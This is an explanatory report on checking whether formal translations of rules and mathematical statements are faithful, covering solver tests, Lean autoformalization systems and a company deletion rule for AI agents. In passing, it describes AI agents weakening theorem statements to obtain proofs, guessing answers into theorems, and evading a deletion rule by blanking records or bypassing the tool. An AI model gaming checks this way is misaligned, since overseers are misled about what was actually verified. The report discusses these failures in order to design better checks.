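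A more realistic standard is that a faithful formula agrees with the text in every case that the text settles. Somebody with the authority to decide the other cases has to do so and record the decisions. The floor and ceiling in AutoCedar follow the same idea. Two faithful formulas can then disagree only about cases that the text leaves open, so a disagreement between competent translators reveals either a mistake by one of them or a case that somebody needs to decide.

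The two-hour meeting lets the translators agree on terms, which they must do before a solver can compare their translations. But if they all agree that "approved" means clicking a button, comparing their formulas will never reveal that the company also accepts approval by phone. It may be better for each translator to list their terms and definitions alone, and for the group to compare those lists before anyone writes a formula.

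### Colorado's benefits system

In Colorado, programmers made such decisions without the authority to do so when they turned the law into code. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how they put wrong rules into the computer system that determined who received public benefits. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain.

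Citron argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they code them, in ways that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review. An appeal may not expose the error, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who put wrong rules into benefits systems did so mostly by mistake or through inattention.

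The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that in 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture because of errors in processing food assistance. Wrongly coded rules were probably not the only cause. A moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens and require copying data by hand from one to another, which gave workers many chances to make mistakes.

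The Medicaid rule was too strict, but a patient would have to know the law to realize that a refusal was wrong. A simple precaution is to require a source for every condition in a formula. Anyone who looked for the income limit in the law would have found that it wasn't there. Looking for each phrase of the rule in the formula catches the opposite error, such as leaving out "who did not request it".

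### Contradiction and vacuity tests

A solver can find some errors from the formula alone. A *contradiction test* checks whether the formula can ever be true, and a *vacuity test* checks whether it can be true for a trivial reason or contains a part that makes no difference. AWS's checks for refund rules that allow nothing or everything are simple examples.

The contradiction test works best with a scenario. One mistake that Greenman and colleagues saw repeatedly was an extra "always" in front of "until". In the deletion rule, it would give:

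G(¬delete(d)) U approve(d)

At every moment before the approval, the formula requires that d *never* happen, then or later. It therefore forbids the deletion forever unless a manager approves it at the first moment. An approval at the first moment makes the formula true, so a test for contradictions misses the problem. The company should instead add a scenario that the rule clearly allows, such as an approval at the second moment and a deletion at the third. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", which shows that the formula blocks a legitimate deletion.

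Vacuity tests look for the opposite problem. A basic one is to ask the solver for a deletion that breaks the rule. Earlier, the formula with the misplaced arrow escaped this test because nobody had told the solver that a record cannot be a manager. One more line in the schema fixes that:

∀x (CustomerRecord(x) → ¬Manager(x))

With this line, the solver can prove that no deletion ever breaks the formula, so the formula is useless as a rule.

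A finer test is to remove one part of the formula at a time and check whether any decision changes. Suppose only staff can approve anything, and somebody has defined Manager so broadly that it covers all staff. Removing Manager(m) then changes nothing, a clear sign of a mistake, since the rule is supposed to distinguish managers from everybody else. But the test cannot reveal a condition that the translator left out, because it only removes parts that are already in the formula.

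### Which check catches which error

The table compares the checks on five errors. Most entries follow from how each check works, and experiments support only some of them.

| Error | Contradiction and vacuity tests | Round trip | Reading a paraphrase next to the rule | Second translation by another person | Deciding example cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced arrow | Caught, if the schema separates records from managers | Caught only if the back-translation is inaccurate | Missed if the paraphrase smooths it over | Caught, unless both make the same slip | Caught by any unapproved deletion |
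| "Who did not request it" is missing | Missed | Missed if the back-translation is accurate | Probably caught | Caught, unless both drop it | Caught only by a manager approving their own request |
| The same manager must approve everything | Missed, unless a scenario has two managers | Caught only if the back-translation is vague | Caught if the paraphrase is explicit | Caught if the other person chose the usual reading | Caught by a log with two managers |
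| An extra "always" blocks approved deletions | Caught with a suitable scenario | Caught only if the back-translation is inaccurate | Easily missed | Caught, unless both make the same slip | Caught by an ordinary approved deletion |
| Blanking a record does not count as deleting it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed if both use the same schema | Caught only if the case describes the blanking |

The solver tests take almost no computing time, so a company can run them on every formula before asking anyone to read it. For a rule that protects something important, reviewing example cases is worth the office manager's time, especially if a solver picks cases where plausible formulas give different results.

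The description of a case should also state what happened without calling it a deletion. If the manager reads "The agent deleted record r204 without approval," they will object, but the engineer won't learn what counts as a deletion. A better description is "The agent replaced every field of record r204 with blanks, and no manager had approved it." If the manager objects to that and the engine would allow it, the engineer needs to change the definition of Deletes.

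## Formalizing claims: the evidence from mathematics and software

Mathematics should be the easiest subject to translate into logic. Mathematicians write precisely and define most of their terms. Lean's users have built a large shared library, Mathlib, with formal definitions of most standard concepts, so a translator seldom has to invent a schema. Lean also checks every step of a proof. If translation is still unreliable under these conditions, a company should expect more trouble with its deletion rule.

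In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues reported that a language model translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes formalizing whole research papers in Lean, proofs included, in about two days each. One 145-page paper took about 36 hours and came to 270,000 lines of Lean. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate of one work-week per undergraduate textbook page, and adds a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, the 145 pages would have taken one person almost 60 years.

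Better models explain much of this, but the organization of the work matters too. In Armstrong's setup, one AI agent maps which statements in the proof depend on which others, then hands small pieces to as many as 12 other agents. Most of these run cheap models that get about 80% of their work right, and stronger models repair the rest. Unreliable models can produce a reliable proof because Lean rejects every step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to read the 270,000 lines.

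### Statements that compile and are wrong

Lean has no such test for the statement of a theorem. A commenter on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) considers a wrongly coded statement a likelier flaw in a Lean proof than a bug in Lean itself. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, illustrate how to read a statement with a familiar inequality about averages. With the names changed, it looks like this:

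```
theorem mean_inequality (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and two hypotheses, hx and hy, which require that neither number is negative. The second line is the conclusion.

If a translator drops the two hypotheses, the statement still *compiles*, meaning Lean accepts it as well formed. But it is false, because for x = y = −1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. An agent that tries to prove it will get stuck, and somebody will probably look for the reason.

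Other errors make a theorem easier to prove. Suppose the sentence is "The square of every negative integer is positive," and the translator writes ℕ, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, where it should have written ℤ, the integers:

```
theorem square_positive (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 > 0
```

No natural number is less than zero, so the hypothesis is never true and the theorem is vacuous. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it and would accept the same proof if the conclusion were n ^ 2 = 7.

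Trying to prove a theorem therefore catches translations that are too strong to be true but misses those that are too weak. An AI agent that cannot prove a statement may also weaken it to get a proof. Armstrong's agents write the most important statements first and "freeze" them, so that no agent can change them later. In *Paper2Lean*'s (2026) pipeline, one agent compares each statement with the source, another repairs any mismatch, and the statements then stay frozen unless the proving agent finds a gap in one. Freezing also preserves any error that the comparison missed.

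Someone who understands the theorem should therefore read its Lean statement. Liehr and colleagues point out that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. They taught people in their field with a game in which a language model writes a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players look for the error.

### How often the statements are faithful

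In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how many statements compile without being faithful. They accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged it faithful. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases, and it mostly erred by rejecting good translations. When an agent could see Lean's error messages, many more of its statements compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness check.

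*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback about meaning. The system first identifies the goal of a problem and separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, then writes the Lean statement. A language model compares this draft with the original problem and lists any parts that are missing, wrong or extra. The system uses this list and Lean's error messages to revise the draft.

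Hirtz and colleagues tested Sage on 300 competition problems from Omni-MATH. Within four tries, it produced a faithful statement that compiled for 73.3% of them, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for this task. With one try, the figures were 50.3% and 26.7%. A separate language model judged faithfulness, so the scores depend partly on its judgments. Sage ran on a model with only 27 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

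Most of the problems are questions, such as "Find the largest n for which …", but a theorem has to be a claim. A translator without the answer can guess one and write it into the theorem. The same small model guessed in 70.9% of cases when it wrote the statement in one step, even with Sage's feedback, compared with 2.7% for the full Sage system. The judge accepted many of the guesses. The one-step version scored 75.0% within four tries, slightly more than Sage, although Hirtz and colleagues found that guessed answers were often false.

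Sage usually avoids guessing by stating that an answer exists. This is closer to the question, but it can make the theorem trivial. "Find all real numbers with x² = x" might become "There is a set S that contains exactly the real numbers with x² = x." One can prove this by defining S as the set of real numbers with x² = x, without finding that they are 0 and 1. Hirtz and colleagues have rules to steer the system away from such statements, but the rules don't always work.

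Failures can also happen on a much larger scale. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, quotes Lean users who found serious problems. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but one reader could not find any without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These forum comments cover only part of the library. Still, Meta had checked the meaning of the translations mainly with other AI models, and human experts found problems quickly.

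Established benchmarks have errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a problem that asks for *a possible* solution, while its formal version requires an extra solution. Both versions are correct and provable, so no proof would have revealed the mismatch. Definitions need the same scrutiny, because if a concept is defined wrongly, theorems that use it are about a different concept. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, earlier tests of faithfulness did not cover definitions.

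### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in a finite time, which proves that such a "blow-up" can occur. The written argument is 166 pages long. OpenAI also published a Lean version, which took GPT-6 Astra 17 hours to write and verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

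Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they differ. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it establishes slightly less. A bound on a term involving the pressure also has a different formula and proof in Lean. Neither difference affects the final theorem, because the Lean proof derives it differently. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, since Lean has checked a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

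They show how this can happen with a small example. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound. Models that translate proofs often depart from the original in this way. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* that such models do not stay faithful when someone rewords a proof or changes a step in it.

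How much the mismatch matters depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know whether the equations can blow up only needs to compare the final Lean statement and its definitions with the question. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a written lemma needs to know that the lemma itself is right. A company could have a similar problem if its employees follow the staff handbook's English explanation of the deletion rule while its policy engine follows a formula. Checking the formula would not show that the handbook is correct.

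The problem statement raised a separate difficulty. The official version, from 2000, has an option that allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses a specially constructed force. As Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, this settles the problem as written, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid without such a force. The difficulty did not come from a translation error. The text itself allowed a solution that most experts had not had in mind, and the AI found it, just as an agent might find a permitted way to make a customer record useless.

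### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any translator can do. In their example, a textbook lists infinitely many polynomials and picks one of them, p. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is obviously true if N exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r do not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. However, a standard Lean operator for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the translation uses this operator, N is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

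To always respond correctly, a translator would have to determine whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all polynomials with nine or more variables besides n, even if it has access to a perfect solver for the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Logicians sort such problems into an infinite series of levels, each harder than the last. Adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N can make the translator's problem as hard as any level in the series. A translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly reports that the text has no translation would therefore need to solve problems beyond every level.

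This worst-case result covers an infinite family of definitions, so it doesn't measure how often translators fail on ordinary texts, where mathematicians usually prove that a number exists before they use it. The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always answer. Lean has another operator for the smallest natural number with a property, Nat.find, which requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator limited to Nat.find would sometimes fail on a valid definition because it couldn't find the proof, but it would not make up a value for N. Bastounis and colleagues likewise conclude that a translator has to return "I don't know" in many cases.

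Company rules can have a milder form of the same flaw. "The customer's account manager must approve the deletion" assumes that every customer has an account manager. A program can check this against the customer list, and the company can decide what should happen to customers without one. The theorem rules out a translator that never needs to ask for clarification.

### Asking the author

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that stops to ask a paper's author about unclear statements. One agent splits the paper into definitions, assumptions and results, and records how they depend on each other. A second agent checks whether each item matches the paper, has exactly one sensible reading, and is correct. If the context settles the reading, the system adopts it and lists it so the author can correct it if necessary. Otherwise it waits for the author's answer. The questions are in ordinary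 mathematical language, so the author doesn't have to read Lean. The system writes the Lean version only after this review.

The developers tried the system on one of their own papers, about the effects of a treatment during extreme events. It listed 94 readings that the paper had left implicit. Four more points came up while it was writing the Lean statements, and only the authors could settle them. One was whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size.

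It also found that five of the paper's seven results did not hold as printed. It constructed a case in which a central formula gives 3/2 but the true effect is 3/4. The error arose because the proof relied on a condition that the paper's assumptions did not guarantee. A false result can usually be repaired in several ways, and the smallest change may give up the part that the author cares about most. The system therefore proposes a repair and leaves the decision to the author whenever the repair would substantially change a main result. In this case the authors accepted weaker versions, and Lean verified all seven revised results, assuming at least one result from another paper.

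The developers report on only three papers, all their own. In the second, all 12 results held as printed. In the third, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. This is too little evidence to estimate how many published papers contain errors, but one proofread paper contained 94 unstated readings, which suggests how much a translator normally fills in without telling anyone. A company could ask for a list of such readings for its own rules. The list might include "Different managers may approve different deletions" and "Only a click on the button counts as approval," and the office manager would probably want to change the second.

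The system can also run without asking questions. It then follows its own recommendations and lists them for later review. The developers suggest this only for a first pass.

### Software specifications

A program's specification has to match what the person who ordered it intended, and it is easy to write one that is too weak. If the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

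Verina, a 2025 benchmark by Zhe Ye and colleagues, has 189 programming tasks in Lean and tests whether a model can write the program, the specification and the proof that they match. With one try per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a correct and complete specification for 51.0% of the tasks but found a proof for only 3.6%. CLEVER, another 2025 benchmark, has 161 problems and compares each model's specification with a hidden reference.

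In these tests, proofs were much harder for the models than specifications. Results in mathematics since then suggest that 3.6% is far below what current models can do. Models have probably improved at writing specifications for short tasks too, although the small models that Dai and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed on most of the harder tasks. A benchmark can compare a specification with a known correct answer, which nobody has for a new program.

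*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* suggests using easily produced proofs to show, for example, that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions. A reader of the post replied that the hard part then becomes getting the specification right, though easily produced proofs also make it easier to revise a specification and try again.

Both points apply to the deletion rule. A company could try to prove that its database software never deletes data without first consulting the policy engine. Until recently, such a proof would have been too expensive for most companies. It would deal with agents that bypass the deletion tool, but it would not settle whether overwriting a record with blanks counts as a deletion.

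### What mathematics has and a safety policy lacks

Many people use the definitions in Mathlib, so a wrong one is likely to cause trouble in somebody's proof. A company usually writes its own definition of "delete" and may be the only one to use it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that the gap between valid proof and faithful translation is especially acute when a model has to invent its own axioms without a library to constrain it. Models are more likely to face this situation with policies than with mathematics.

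Mathematicians also try to prove their statements, which exposes many that are too strong. A company usually puts a policy formula straight into use, and an attacker may be the first to notice if it is too weak.

When PaperFormalizer asks what a constant may depend on, the authors can usually answer from their knowledge of the argument. But if a policy forbids "harm", its writers may never have decided what the word covers, and people affected by the policy may not accept the writers' definition.

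The greatest difference is how much of the text a machine can check. Lean checks the proofs in Armstrong's 270,000 lines, so a person needs to compare only the main theorem and the definitions it depends on with the paper. The deletion rule has no proof to check, so a person has to compare its entire one-line formula with the English.
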